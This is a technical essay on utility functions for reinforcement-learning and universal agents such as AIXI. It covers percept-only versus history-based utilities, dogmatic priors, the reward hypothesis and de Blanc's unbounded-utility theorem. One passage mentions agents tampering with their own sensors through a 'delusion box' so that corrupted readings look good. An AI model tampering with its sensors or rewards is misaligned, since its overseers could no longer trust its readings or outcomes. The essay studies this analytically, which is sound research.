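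This is a standard result about partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), models in which the agent's actions affect a hidden state that the agent observes only partially. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe the posterior over the hidden state, given all past observations and actions, as "strategy independent". *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) states the rule for updating this posterior for "executable" policies, which use only the agent's own observations and beliefs. Because of that condition, $\pi(h)$ does not depend on $s$. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for rewards that arrive each cycle. Replacing a reward that depends on the hidden state with its average under the agent's current beliefs does not change the expected reward given those beliefs and the chosen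 action, even when the original policy depends on the whole history.

### What goes wrong without the actions

If the agent keeps only its percepts, it has to add up the probabilities of all the action sequences that it might have taken along the way:

$$P_\pi(s,x) = \sum_y \pi(h)\, Q(s, x \,\|\, y), \quad \text{where } h \text{ combines } y \text{ and } x.$$

Now $\pi(h)$ differs between terms of the sum, so it does not cancel. The probability of $s$ given the percepts therefore depends on the agent's policy, and there may be no single function of percepts that gives every policy the right score.

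The two-pill case shows this with numbers. Let $U$ be 1 if the friend lives and 0 if he dies. Suppose that the chooser's only percept after the choice is a report that the friend is "well" or "dead", and that no percept shows which pill the chooser took. The reports are normally 95% reliable. If the friend had an even chance of surviving before the report, "well" normally means a 95% chance that he is alive, and "dead" a 5% chance. A natural percept-only score is therefore 0.95 for "well" and 0.05 for "dead".

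Pill A cures the friend and leads to the report "dead", so the percept-only score gives it 0.05. Pill B kills him and leads to the report "well", so it gets 0.95 and ranks higher. The history-based score also depends on the pill. After pill A, the report "dead" is no evidence that he is dead, and $u(A, \text{"dead"}) = 1$. Similarly, $u(B, \text{"well"}) = 0$. This score ranks pill A higher, as $U$ does.

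Giving "dead" the higher number would make the percept-only score pick pill A, but the same person may also have ordinary options. Suppose an ordinary medicine would give the friend a 90% chance of survival, compared with 20% without treatment, and reports in both cases are 95% reliable as usual.

| Action | Chance that the friend lives | Chance of the report "well" |
|---|---|---|
| Pill A | 1 | 0 |
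| Ordinary medicine | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| No treatment | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Pill B | 0 | 1 |

The 0.86 for the medicine is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, and the 0.23 comes about in the same way. With only two possible reports, a percept-only score $v$ gives each action the expected value

$$v(\text{"dead"}) + P(\text{"well"})\,\bigl[v(\text{"well"}) - v(\text{"dead"})\bigr].$$

If "well" has the higher score, $v$ ranks the four actions by their chance of producing that report, with pill B first and pill A last. If "dead" has the higher score, pill A comes first, but giving no treatment then ranks above giving the medicine. If the scores are equal, all four actions tie. So no percept-only function ranks the actions by the friend's actual chances.

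The history-based score avoids this problem because it can assign the same report different values after different actions. After the medicine, "well" means a 99.4% chance that the friend is alive, and "dead" means a 32.1% chance. Weighted by how often each report comes, these average to 0.86 × 0.994 + 0.14 × 0.321 = 0.9, which equals the expected $U$ of giving the medicine.

Hibbard makes the same point about agents that can tamper with their own sensors, for example by using a delusion box. An agent can treat a corrupted reading as worthless only if its utility function depends on the action that corrupted it.

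All this assumes that the percepts don't reveal the action. If the chooser's percepts include the label on the pill, a percept-only function can use the label to tell the cases apart. The commenter's claim is false for percepts in the usual sense, but it is correct if the commenter's internal sensors count as a source of percepts and register every action the agent takes, because the percept sequence then contains the full history.

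### What the conversion costs

The function $u$ combines the agent's values with its prior, and nobody can separate the two by looking at $u$ alone. Suppose someone gives a history the value 0.9. She may believe that her friend is cured with probability 0.9, or she may be sure that he is cured but has a permanent limp, which she counts as 0.9 of a full recovery. She then learns from a better model of pill production that 40% of pills are duds, not 10%. In the first case, the value should fall to 0.6. In the second, the new figure may be irrelevant, and the value should then stay at 0.9. She needs to go back to $U$ to find out which case applies.

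This problem arises when the prior needs replacing, perhaps because it gave zero probability to something that turned out to be true. Ordinary learning does not cause it. If she reads a notice recalling the pills, the notice becomes part of $h$, and $u(h)$ already allows for it. Sinha and Mahajan note a practical form of the problem. The posterior depends on the model of the system, though not on the policy, so an agent without a model can't calculate it.

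*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, another forum post, explains why one might want to keep beliefs and values separate. People tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong in a way that values can't. The post's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition proposal, in which an AI would work out what an ideal humanity would prefer, partly by correcting people's mistaken beliefs while treating their values with much more respect. The AI could not do this with $u$ alone. Preferences over actions don't settle which part is belief and which is value either. The post credits Vladimir Nesov with observing that preferences represented by a probability function and a utility function can also be represented by two probability functions, and that one can mix these until it is unclear which expresses beliefs.

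The conversion can also hide how much an agent fails to achieve through ignorance. Researchers often judge a learning agent by its Bayesian regret, the gap between its expected utility and that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Suppose an agent must flip one of two switches in every cycle. One switch feeds a distant village, the other does nothing, and no percept will ever show which is which. With even odds, the agent feeds the village half the time in expectation, while the reference agent feeds it every time, so the regret is 0.5 per cycle. After the conversion, each switch has a value of 0.5 regardless of which one works, so the reference agent also gets 0.5 and the regret is zero. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* uses a similar example to show that the conversion preserves expected utility but not regret. It adds that the converted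 function is more complex than the original, which can make the problem much slower to solve with a general-purpose learning algorithm.

The conversion also need not produce a sum of rewards for each time step, the form of utility function that reinforcement learning usually assumes. For example, a traveller with two days to live might want to see the sea exactly once. Her utility function depends only on what she sees, but it can't be written as a sum of fixed rewards for each day's view. The reward for seeing the sea would have to be positive on both days for a single visit on either day to be better than none, but then two visits would have a higher total reward than one.

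Finally, someone must still specify $U$. The formula for $u$ averages the utilities of worlds but does not supply them. It also requires hypotheses that describe the hidden facts, which de Blanc's environments leave out.

### The memory wipe

The proof assumes a complete record of the agent's actions, which people do not have. In the offer described earlier, from the comments on *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, you kill someone for $100, and then a drug or hypnosis makes you forget it for good. Let $U$ be 1 if the potential victim lives, plus 0.01 if you get the money. Then $U$ is 1 if you refuse and 0.01 if you accept. The complete history includes the killing even after you forget it, so $u$ also gives 0.01 for accepting.

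But suppose you score each option by what you would remember at the end. If you accept, you would remember an ordinary life and have an unexplained $100. Most people who find an unexplained $100 have killed nobody, so you might put the chance that everyone is unharmed at 99.9%. Accepting then scores 0.999 + 0.01 = 1.009, slightly more than refusing. This repeats the mistake that favored pill B, because your final memories don't include the action.

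It has also brought back the dependence on the policy. An unexplained $100 is strong evidence that you killed someone if your policy is to accept all such offers, but not if your policy is to refuse them. Your memories could be identical in the two cases, so no single score for those memories is right for both policies.

At the moment of choice, this does little harm to an agent that applies $u$ to complete future histories, because it can foresee the killing and the wipe. After the wipe, it can no longer calculate $u$, so it won't know, for instance, that it has reason to confess or to support the victim's family. Any agent with limited memory has a milder form of this problem. Sinha and Mahajan discuss programs that keep only a fixed number of their latest observations and actions, which in general are not enough to predict what will happen next or how much reward to expect.

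Real agents also face a deeper difficulty, because the world can act on them without going through their senses. Everitt and Hutter model this by letting the hidden state alter the agent's policy from one cycle to the next. Suppose someone may have given a woman a drug that makes people do the opposite of what they intend, and she finds that she has taken the left-hand road. She is sober if her policy was to go left, and drugged if it was to go right. Her history is the same in both cases, but what she can infer from it about the drug depends on her policy. The cancellation in the proof fails even with a perfect record, because the probability of her action depends on a hidden fact.

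### Any policy maximises something

So far, the worry has been that functions of an agent's evidence can express too little. There is an opposite worry about history-based functions, which is that they can express anything. Take any deterministic policy $\pi^*$ and define

$$u^*(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi^* \text{ gives} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

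An agent that follows $\pi^*$ gets a utility of 1 in every environment and under every prior, and no policy can do better. So a robot that spins on the spot until its battery runs out is a perfect utility maximiser.

This function came up in the comments on de Blanc's post during an argument about circular preferences. One commenter described a traveller who prefers Alaska when in Boston, California when in Alaska, and Boston when in California, and so keeps driving in a circle. No utility function that takes only the traveller's location as input can represent these preferences, since it would have to rank Alaska above Boston, Boston above California, and California above Alaska. A function with a richer input avoids the contradiction. Another commenter pointed out that any decision procedure can trivially be represented this way, by setting utility to 1 when the agent follows the procedure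 and 0 when it doesn't.

The trick works because a history contains the agent's actions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that if outcomes are histories, the lotteries for two different actions cannot share any outcomes. Conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's relate one preference to another mostly through outcomes the lotteries share, so they place hardly any limits on the agent's actual choices. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* similarly concludes that rewards that may depend on the history can make any policy optimal under any prior. Without further assumptions, such rewards therefore can't be used to distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behavior. The paper favors rewards that depend only on the environment's current state, meaning how it would respond to any further actions, and not on how the agent got there.

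A percept-only function can also make any policy optimal in a trivial sense, because if it gives every percept sequence the same value, all policies tie. The function $u^*$ does more than this. It ranks $\pi^*$ strictly above every policy that has some chance of departing from it. No percept-only function can do that when the percepts ignore the actions. In that case the probability of a percept sequence is $P(x)$ under every policy, so

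$$E_\pi[v] = \sum_x P(x)\, v(x),$$

and $\pi$ does not appear on the right-hand side. A machine that watches a film and has buttons with no perceptible effect must be indifferent between all ways of pressing them, whatever it likes to see.

### Which restriction changes behavior

A percept-only utility function therefore restricts how an agent can choose, and observers could detect a violation. Suppose a machine has three buttons. The first delivers coffee, the second does nothing, and the third delivers the same coffee but also floods a village that the agent will never see or hear about. The agent knows all this in advance, but its later percepts never reveal which of the two coffee buttons it pressed. If it prefers the first button to the second and the second to the third, no percept-only function fits its choices. Both coffee buttons lead to the same percepts, so such a function must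 give them the same value, but the agent's preferences put the second button strictly between them.

The restriction disappears if the function can also take actions as input. The conversion then turns any utility function over worlds into one over histories that makes the same policies optimal, provided that the prior is fixed, the record is complete and the world affects the agent only through its percepts. The agent at the coffee machine can avoid the flood by assigning a low value to pressing that button. However, it cannot express in this form why the button is bad, which it will need to know if it ever discovers that the sluice was broken all along.

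Some history-based utility functions, such as that of the traveller who wants to see the sea once, cannot be written as a sum of rewards, so a theorem proved for reward sums may not hold for every history-based function.

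## Theorems about universal agents

Most theorems about universal agents assume that utility is a sum of rewards, which is a narrower assumption than perception-determination. One commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* had seen such assumptions in AI and philosophy, and thought people made them in order to prove theorems, not because they were confused about what anyone can value. The commenter cited Hutter's work on AIXI as an example, and the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, as an exception whose theorems did not use the assumption. Two years later the commenter found a different kind of exception, a paper by Daniel Dewey that used perception-determined functions but contained no theorems. Someone replied that such functions don't describe human values well.

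### One domain for every hypothesis

The programs that a universal prior covers may share no internal structure. One might simulate atoms, another might update a grid of black and white cells, and a third might read its percepts from a long table. For an agent to maximise the number of living humans, someone would have to specify which arrangements of atoms count as humans in the first program and which patterns of cells count in the second, and the third contains nothing to count. But all three programs output percepts in the same format, so a utility function over percepts can score every program, including those nobody has thought of.

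Finding something like a human inside each program wouldn't be enough. One objection in the discussion of *Save the princess*, a forum post about AIXI and utility functions, is that the agent would apply its utility function to approximations of the world selected for predicting its sensory inputs rather than for getting utilities right. For example, a program that generates plausible letters from a woman's brother may predict her mail as well as one that simulates the brother.

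Another advantage is that percepts arrive one at a time, and an agent can often estimate the utility of an infinite sequence from its beginning. De Blanc calls a utility function computable if a program can calculate, from any finite prefix, lower and upper bounds that converge to the true utility as the prefix grows. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then after ten cycles later rewards can add at most 1/1024 in total, so the bounds are less than 0.001 apart.

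Some perception-determined functions are not computable in this sense. For example, let the utility be 1 if a traveller sees the sea at least once and 0 otherwise. Until she sees it, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1, so if she never does, the bounds never meet. De Blanc's theorem assumes something weaker than computability.

Rewards also give an agent feedback, because it can compare the reward it expected with the reward it received and adjust its predictions. An agent gets no such feedback if it wants people to be alive on an island it will never hear from.

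### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI's rule combines a universal prior with a plan for the rest of the agent's life. *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, another forum post, gives the version for an agent that lives for $m$ cycles. With $y$ for actions and $x$ for percepts, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{y_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\bigl[r(x_k)+\cdots+r(x_m)\bigr]\;\xi(x_{1:m}\,\|\,y_{1:m}).$$

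It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\xi(x_{1:m}\,\|\,y_{1:m})$ is the probability of the percepts $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ if the agent takes the actions $y_1, \ldots, y_m$. It is an average over all candidate environments, weighted by the universal prior. The actions and percepts before cycle $k$ are the ones that really occurred, so environments that predicted them badly contribute little.
- $r(x_k)+\cdots+r(x_m)$ is the total reward from now until the end. The function $r$ reads off the reward that each percept contains.
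- Each sum adds up the results over the percepts that might arrive in one cycle.
- Each maximum picks the best action for a cycle. It stands to the right of the sums for earlier percepts because the agent will have seen those percepts by the time it chooses.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action that starts the best plan.

Suppose a machine runs for two cycles and can pull one of two levers in each. Lever B always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever A always gives 1 in one environment and always gives 0 in another, and the two environments are equally likely. If the machine pulls A first and gets 1, it should pull A again, for a total of 2. If it gets 0, it should switch to B, for a total of 0.6. Starting with A is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, while starting with B is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The machine should start with A, although B gives more on average in a single cycle.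 The rule accounts for what the machine could learn from its first pull, so nobody has to program it to experiment.

For an agent that lives forever, the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma_t r_t$ replaces the plain total.

This rule is stricter than perception-determination requires, because AIXI uses its observations only as evidence about future rewards. It is indifferent between a view of the sea and a blank wall if the rewards are the same. Any other function of the percepts $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ could replace the bracket without changing the structure of the rule.

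### Optimality and the choice of prior

Hutter at first claimed that the agent makes "optimal decisions in any environment", provided only that the environment is sampled from a computable probability distribution (message quoted in Dai 2002, *Re: decision theory papers*). The meaning of this claim depends on how "optimal" is defined.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) review several definitions, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the discount weights have a finite sum, and that the sets of actions and percepts are finite. Under these conditions, every environment has an optimal policy, and so does the weighted mixture of all environments, $\xi$. AIXI is defined as a policy that is optimal for $\xi$.

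AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher expected reward than AIXI under the mixture, because every environment has a positive weight, but AIXI already maximizes this expected reward.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that scores a policy by how well it does across all environments. If $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of $\nu$, the score is

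$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

The measure relies on every environment giving rewards in the same units. This lets the formula add up a policy's results from tasks as different as playing chess and steering a boat. AIXI has the highest possible score because the formula is the expected reward that AIXI maximises. No policy can score exactly 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

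These results turned out to be much weaker than they seem. A universal prior depends on the choice of programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. In predicting a computable sequence, changing the language changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

For any computable policy, such as staying in one room, "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The paper then builds a new universal prior that gives this environment $1/\varepsilon$ times the weight of $\xi$, for a small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent assigns a probability of about 99% that leaving the room will end all rewards. Leaving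 is then worth less than 0.01, even if the agent would otherwise get the maximum reward of 1, so the agent stays if staying is worth 0.02.

The agent also never finds out that the threat is false. The two hypotheses predict the same percepts as long as it stays in the room, so experience there never changes their relative probabilities. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic. Such a prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, as a universal prior must.

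AIXI with a dogmatic prior can have a Legg–Hutter score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible under the original prior. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal prior gives it almost the highest possible score. A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. If the agent's lifetime is finite, there is a universal prior under which all policies have the same score, because the programs scramble the agent's actions with random bits, so its actions make no difference to the percepts it expects.

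Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior, but it is trivial because every policy is Pareto optimal. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, there is another environment that leads both to a point where they choose differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever after A's choice and 0 forever after B's. B does worse than A there, so it can't be at least as good as A in every environment.

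Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the language used to define the prior. They attribute this dependence to a lack of exploration. A discounting agent has to start collecting rewards early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, and may never gather the evidence that would correct that prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores more, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero whatever the language. But it takes exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward, and its shortfall can also shrink to zero because it has fallen into a trap where every policy does badly.

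The original claims would still fail for a wider class of utility functions, because that class would include reward sums, for which the dogmatic prior is a counterexample.

### Continuous utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter extended the existence result from reward sums to any continuous utility function on histories. The extended result covers some agents whose utility doesn't depend on reward, such as Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because their utility functions assign value to surprise.

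A utility function is continuous if what happens in the distant future makes little difference to it. For any infinite history and any margin of error, there must be a number of cycles after which no possible continuation can change the utility by more than that margin. In symbols, if $h_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ cycles of the infinite history $h$, then

$$u(h) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{h' \text{ begins with } h_{1:n}} u(h') = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{h' \text{ begins with } h_{1:n}} u(h').$$

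The infimum is the lowest utility still possible after $n$ cycles, and the supremum is the highest. De Blanc's computable functions are continuous because their upper and lower bounds converge. Continuity doesn't require the bounds to be computable.

Wyeth and Hutter use continuity and compactness to prove that an optimal policy exists, and cite a similar argument in earlier work on discounting. Compactness means roughly that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a single policy. Compactness holds because the agent has finitely many actions and percepts.

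The construction starts with an infinite sequence of policies whose expected utilities converge to the supremum over all policies. Infinitely many of them must have the same first action, and the construction keeps only those. There are only finitely many ways to respond to the possible first percepts, so infinitely many of the remaining policies also agree on their second action after every first percept. The construction keeps these and repeats the step for longer histories. The actions fixed at each step define a policy $\pi^*$. For any $n$, the original sequence contains policies that agree with $\pi^*$ for $n$ cycles and have expected utilities arbitrarily close to the supremum.

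It remains to show that $\pi^*$ is as good as the policies that approach it. If two policies agree for the first $n$ cycles, each history of that length has the same probability under both. Their expected utilities therefore differ by at most the largest gap in utility between the best and worst continuations of any such history. If $u$ is continuous, this gap shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so $\pi^*$ itself attains the highest expected utility. For discounted rewards, Leike and Hutter bound the gap by the share of the total discount weight that remains after $n$ cycles.

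Wyeth and Hutter also describe a utility function with no optimal policy. An agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting. Pressing in cycle 10 gives 0.9, and pressing in cycle 11 gives about 0.909. It is always better to wait one more cycle, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

In this case, the policies "press in cycle 10", "press in cycle 100" and so on converge to "never press", which is much worse than any of them. The utility function is not continuous, because even after a million cycles of waiting, the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1. Discounting removes the problem. If the agent multiplies the reward by $0.9^t$, the best time to press is cycle 4, which gives a utility of about 0.49.

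A perception-determined function can fail in the same way. Suppose the traveller who wants to see the sea at least once has a single bus ticket. If she leaves on day $t$, the bus reaches the sea with probability $1 - 1/t$. Her utility depends only on what she sees, but she has no best day to leave.

The paper's computability result is more limited. A program can approximate a number from below by printing increasing lower bounds that converge to it, though a reader can't tell how close the latest bound is. Universal agents have to use such numbers because some candidate programs stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the probability missing because of these programs as the agent's estimate of its chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter explore another interpretation, in which the agent doesn't know what comes next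 and assumes the worst possible continuation.

On this pessimistic reading, if programs can approximate the utilities and the environment's probabilities from below, a program can also approximate from below the highest expected utility that policies can approach. The program looks $n$ cycles ahead, gives each history the lowest utility still possible, finds the best plan for those $n$ cycles, and then increases $n$. This doesn't give the agent a way to choose its actions, because an action whose latest lower bound is 0.5 may still turn out to be better than one whose latest lower bound is 0.6.

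Wyeth and Hutter also state that a utility function of this kind must be continuous, but their own example contradicts this. A program can approximate the button-presser's utility from below by printing 0 until the agent presses the button and then printing the reward. The approximation result still holds if "highest" means a level that policies can approach, but continuity must be assumed separately to ensure that some policy reaches that level.

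### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal that the agent receives. If reward sums could express every goal, theorems about wider classes of utility functions would be unnecessary.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true. If preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, they can be represented by a utility function $u$ on histories. Each reward can then be set to the change in $u$. The traveller who wants to see the sea exactly once would get 1 for her first view of it, −1 for her second and 0 for any after that, so her rewards always add up to her utility so far.

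In this form the hypothesis is true but not very useful, because the reward for a view depends on everything that came before. Someone has to remember the whole history to calculate it. Bowling and colleagues therefore asked when a Markov reward is enough, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, which consists of an observation and an action. This requires a fifth condition. Write $s \cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with step $s$ added in front. Then for every step $s$ there must be a discount factor $\gamma(s)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

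$$u(s\cdot A) - u(s\cdot B) = \gamma(s)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr].$$

An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it, and it has to shrink all differences by the same factor. (The paper expresses the condition as indifference between two lotteries, without mentioning utilities.) Preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there are rewards $r(s)$ for which

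$$u(s\cdot h) = r(s) + \gamma(s)\,u(h).$$

Applying this formula repeatedly gives a discounted sum of rewards, where the discount factor may differ between steps.

The traveller violates the fifth condition. Let $A$ be a day at the sea and $B$ a day at home. On their own, $A$ has utility 1 and $B$ has utility 0. After one day at the sea, $A$ would be a second visit and bring her utility to 0, while $B$ would keep it at 1. The difference changes from 1 to −1, so $\gamma$ would have to be −1.

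Other goals violate the original four conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service that keeps the expected number of accidents below a limit. It prefers a slow schedule to a fast one that exceeds the limit. But if it mixes each with the same very safe schedule, both mixtures may stay below the limit, and it then prefers the mixture with the fast schedule. This violates independence, so even a history-based utility function can't represent the goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the reward hypothesis a dogma and argues that researchers should be aware of the restrictions they accept when they express a goal as a reward.

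Wyeth and Hutter note that results of this kind typically rely on Markov assumptions that don't apply to universal agents. Bowling and colleagues, however, allow environments that depend on the whole history and require only the reward to be Markov. Their theorem still doesn't make Wyeth and Hutter's redundant, because a continuous utility function can violate the fifth condition, as the traveller's does if she has two days to live.

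A reward representation also doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. Suppose a second traveller wants as many days at the sea as possible, and the bus would give her at most one. Her preferences satisfy all five conditions, with a reward of 1 for each day at the sea and no discounting, but she still has no best day to leave.

Bowling and colleagues also consider rewards that come from a designer who observes more than the agent does. If pressing a button floods a village the agent can't see, a designer who can see the village could send a lower reward. The agent would then avoid the flood, though its utility function would still depend only on percepts. This works only for events the designer observes.

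### What the proofs need

None of the positive results requires the utility function to ignore the agent's actions. The existence proof compares histories by how long they agree, and it works whether the utility function depends on actions, percepts or both. The theorems about AIXI use a utility function that leaves out actions because, in the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the reward is part of the percept.

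The existence proof needs continuity or another condition that can replace it. Bounded rewards and discount weights with a finite sum guarantee continuity, because together they limit how much the distant future can matter. A finite lifetime also guarantees it. Converting a utility function over worlds into one over histories doesn't always produce a continuous function. For example, a utility function over worlds that depends only on whether the agent ever sees the sea is discontinuous, and it remains so after the conversion.

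The need for a common domain is more practical than logical. The proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal uses only a bounded score for each policy in each environment and a positive weight for each environment. In principle, a designer could write a separate utility function for every hypothesis, such as one that counts atoms in the right arrangement and another that counts patterns of cells, and the proof would still hold. But there are infinitely many hypotheses, so the designer would need a general rule for writing these functions. A function of percepts or histories already provides such a rule.

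Wyeth and Hutter assume that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, which makes the space of histories compact. A continuous function on a compact space is bounded, so their existence result for continuous utility functions excludes the unbounded utilities that de Blanc studied.

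## Unbounded utilities and undefined expectations

A utility function is unbounded if outcomes can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad. Two examples are the number of living humans and the number on a population counter with room for any number of digits. De Blanc showed that if an agent has a prior like AIXI's and a utility function that is perception-determined and unbounded, then under fairly mild conditions none of its policies has a finite expected utility. The agent therefore can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

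### The two theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a first version for an agent that enters a whole number into an unknown machine and gets a whole number back. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, $k$. If $U(n)$ is the utility of the output $n$, the expected utility of entering $k$ is

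$$\sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k)),$$

where $f$ runs over the hypotheses about the machine and $p(f)$ is the probability of each. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far.
- A computable function $\bar p$ gives a positive lower bound on their probabilities. If program $n$ computes one of these hypotheses, the hypothesis has a probability of at least $\bar p(n)$.
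- The absolute value of $U$ is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

The sum then diverges for every untried input. The sum always converges when $U$ is bounded, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The 2009 theorem covers agents that act and perceive in cycles. The assumptions about the prior are much the same. Every computable environment has a positive probability, and a computable function $\rho$ takes the number of a program for that environment and returns a lower bound on this probability. The utility function takes only percepts as input and must be what de Blanc calls computably unbounded from above. This means that some program reads a finite string of percepts and returns a lower bound on the utility that holds whatever percepts follow. The program may run forever on some strings, but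 for every number $m$ there must be a string, consistent with the percepts so far, for which it returns a number greater than $m$.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either $+\infty$ or undefined. If the utility function is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is either $-\infty$ or undefined, and if both conditions hold, it is undefined.

For example, suppose a machine watches a lamp and gets one point for every green cycle before the lamp first goes dark, or nothing if the lamp never goes dark. After seven green cycles and a dark one, the machine is certain of seven points. A longer green run followed by a dark cycle guarantees more, so the theorem applies. This utility function is discontinuous, as any unbounded utility function must be when there are only finitely many possible percepts. De Blanc also allows infinitely many possible percepts,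 in which case a utility function can be both continuous and unbounded.

### A simple case

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a universal prior that gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. For any number $n$, a program can search for a percept string worth more than $n^2$, output it one percept at a time whatever the agent does, and then repeat some fixed percept forever. For the lamp, the output could be $n^2 + 1$ green cycles followed by darkness.

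The instructions take the same number of bits, $c$, for every $n$, and writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ more. The program therefore has a weight of about

$$2^{-(c + \log_2 n)} = \frac{2^{-c}}{n},$$

and it contributes more than $n^2 \times 2^{-c}/n = 2^{-c}\,n$ to the expected utility of any policy. If $c$ is 100, this contribution reaches 1 when $n$ is $2^{100}$, and it keeps growing after that. (The program also needs a few bits to mark where $n$ ends. They slow the growth but don't stop it.) Infinitely many terms of the sum are therefore greater than 1, and no order of adding them up gives a finite total.

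This version doesn't cover de Blanc's example of a prior, which gives program number $i$ the weight $2^{-i}$. If programs are listed from shortest to longest, a 20-bit program is numbered around one million. Its weight is then around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ instead of $2^{-20}$, and a payoff of $n^2$ is far too small to compensate. The theorem has to work for any prior with a computable lower bound, however fast that bound falls, so de Blanc chose payoffs that outgrow every computable function.

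### The proof

Let $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$ be a list of all programs that take a whole number and return one, and define

$$B(n) = \max_{k \le n} \theta_k(0).$$

This is the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs returns on input 0, ignoring those that never halt. It resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

If $f$ is computable, then $B(n) > f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. Otherwise, some constant $c$ would satisfy $f(n) + c > B(n)$ for every $n$. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in the list, so for some $m$, program number $m$ returns $f(m) + c$. This program is one of the first $m$, so $B(m)$ is at least $f(m) + c$, which contradicts the choice of $c$.

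De Blanc next defines a search function $H$ that takes a number $m$ and finds a percept string that begins with the percepts so far and has a guaranteed utility of at least $m$. $H$ goes through all pairs of a string and a number of steps. For each pair, it runs the program that calculates the guarantees on that string for that many steps, and moves on if the program hasn't finished. The step limit is needed because the program may never finish on some strings. Since a suitable string exists, $H$ eventually finds one.

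For each program $\theta_n$, one can write an environment that calculates $\theta_n(0)$, passes the result to $H$, outputs the string that $H$ finds, and then outputs a fixed percept forever. Let $G(n)$ be the number of the program for this environment. $G$ is computable even if $\theta_n$ never halts, because writing a program doesn't require running it.

For each $j$, choose the program among the first $j$ that returns $B(j)$, and let $q_j$ be the environment built from it. Every policy gets a utility of at least $B(j)$ in $q_j$. The prior probability of $q_j$ can't be arbitrarily small compared with $j$, because

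$$\frac{1}{P(q_j)} \le \bar\rho(j), \quad \text{where } \bar\rho(j) = \left\lceil \max_{k \le j} \frac{1}{\rho(G(k))} \right\rceil.$$

The function $\bar\rho$ is computable, so $B(j)$ exceeds $\bar\rho(j)$ for infinitely many $j$. For each such $j$, the probability of $q_j$ times its utility is at least 1. The series again has infinitely many terms of at least 1, so the expected utility can't be finite.

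Experience does not help the agent rule out any $q_j$, because each one reproduces every percept the agent has received so far. By Bayes' rule, evidence cannot lower the probability of a hypothesis that predicted it with certainty. After a million ordinary cycles, the agent still has to consider environments that output those same million percepts and then an enormous payoff.

The comparison between policies remains undefined even if we leave out environments that, like these, treat all policies alike. A few more bits turn $q_j$ into an environment that yields high utility only if the agent presses a certain button in the next cycle, or into one that does so only if the agent doesn't press it. The difference between pressing and not pressing then contains infinitely many large terms of both signs.

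### Where the proof uses perceptions

The proof relies on perception-determination when it concludes that $q_j$ is worth at least $B(j)$. If utility depends only on percepts, a program can guarantee a payoff by writing out the right string. For example, an agent that values a high number on its population counter must assign high utility to a program that prints such a number, but an agent that values living humans need not.

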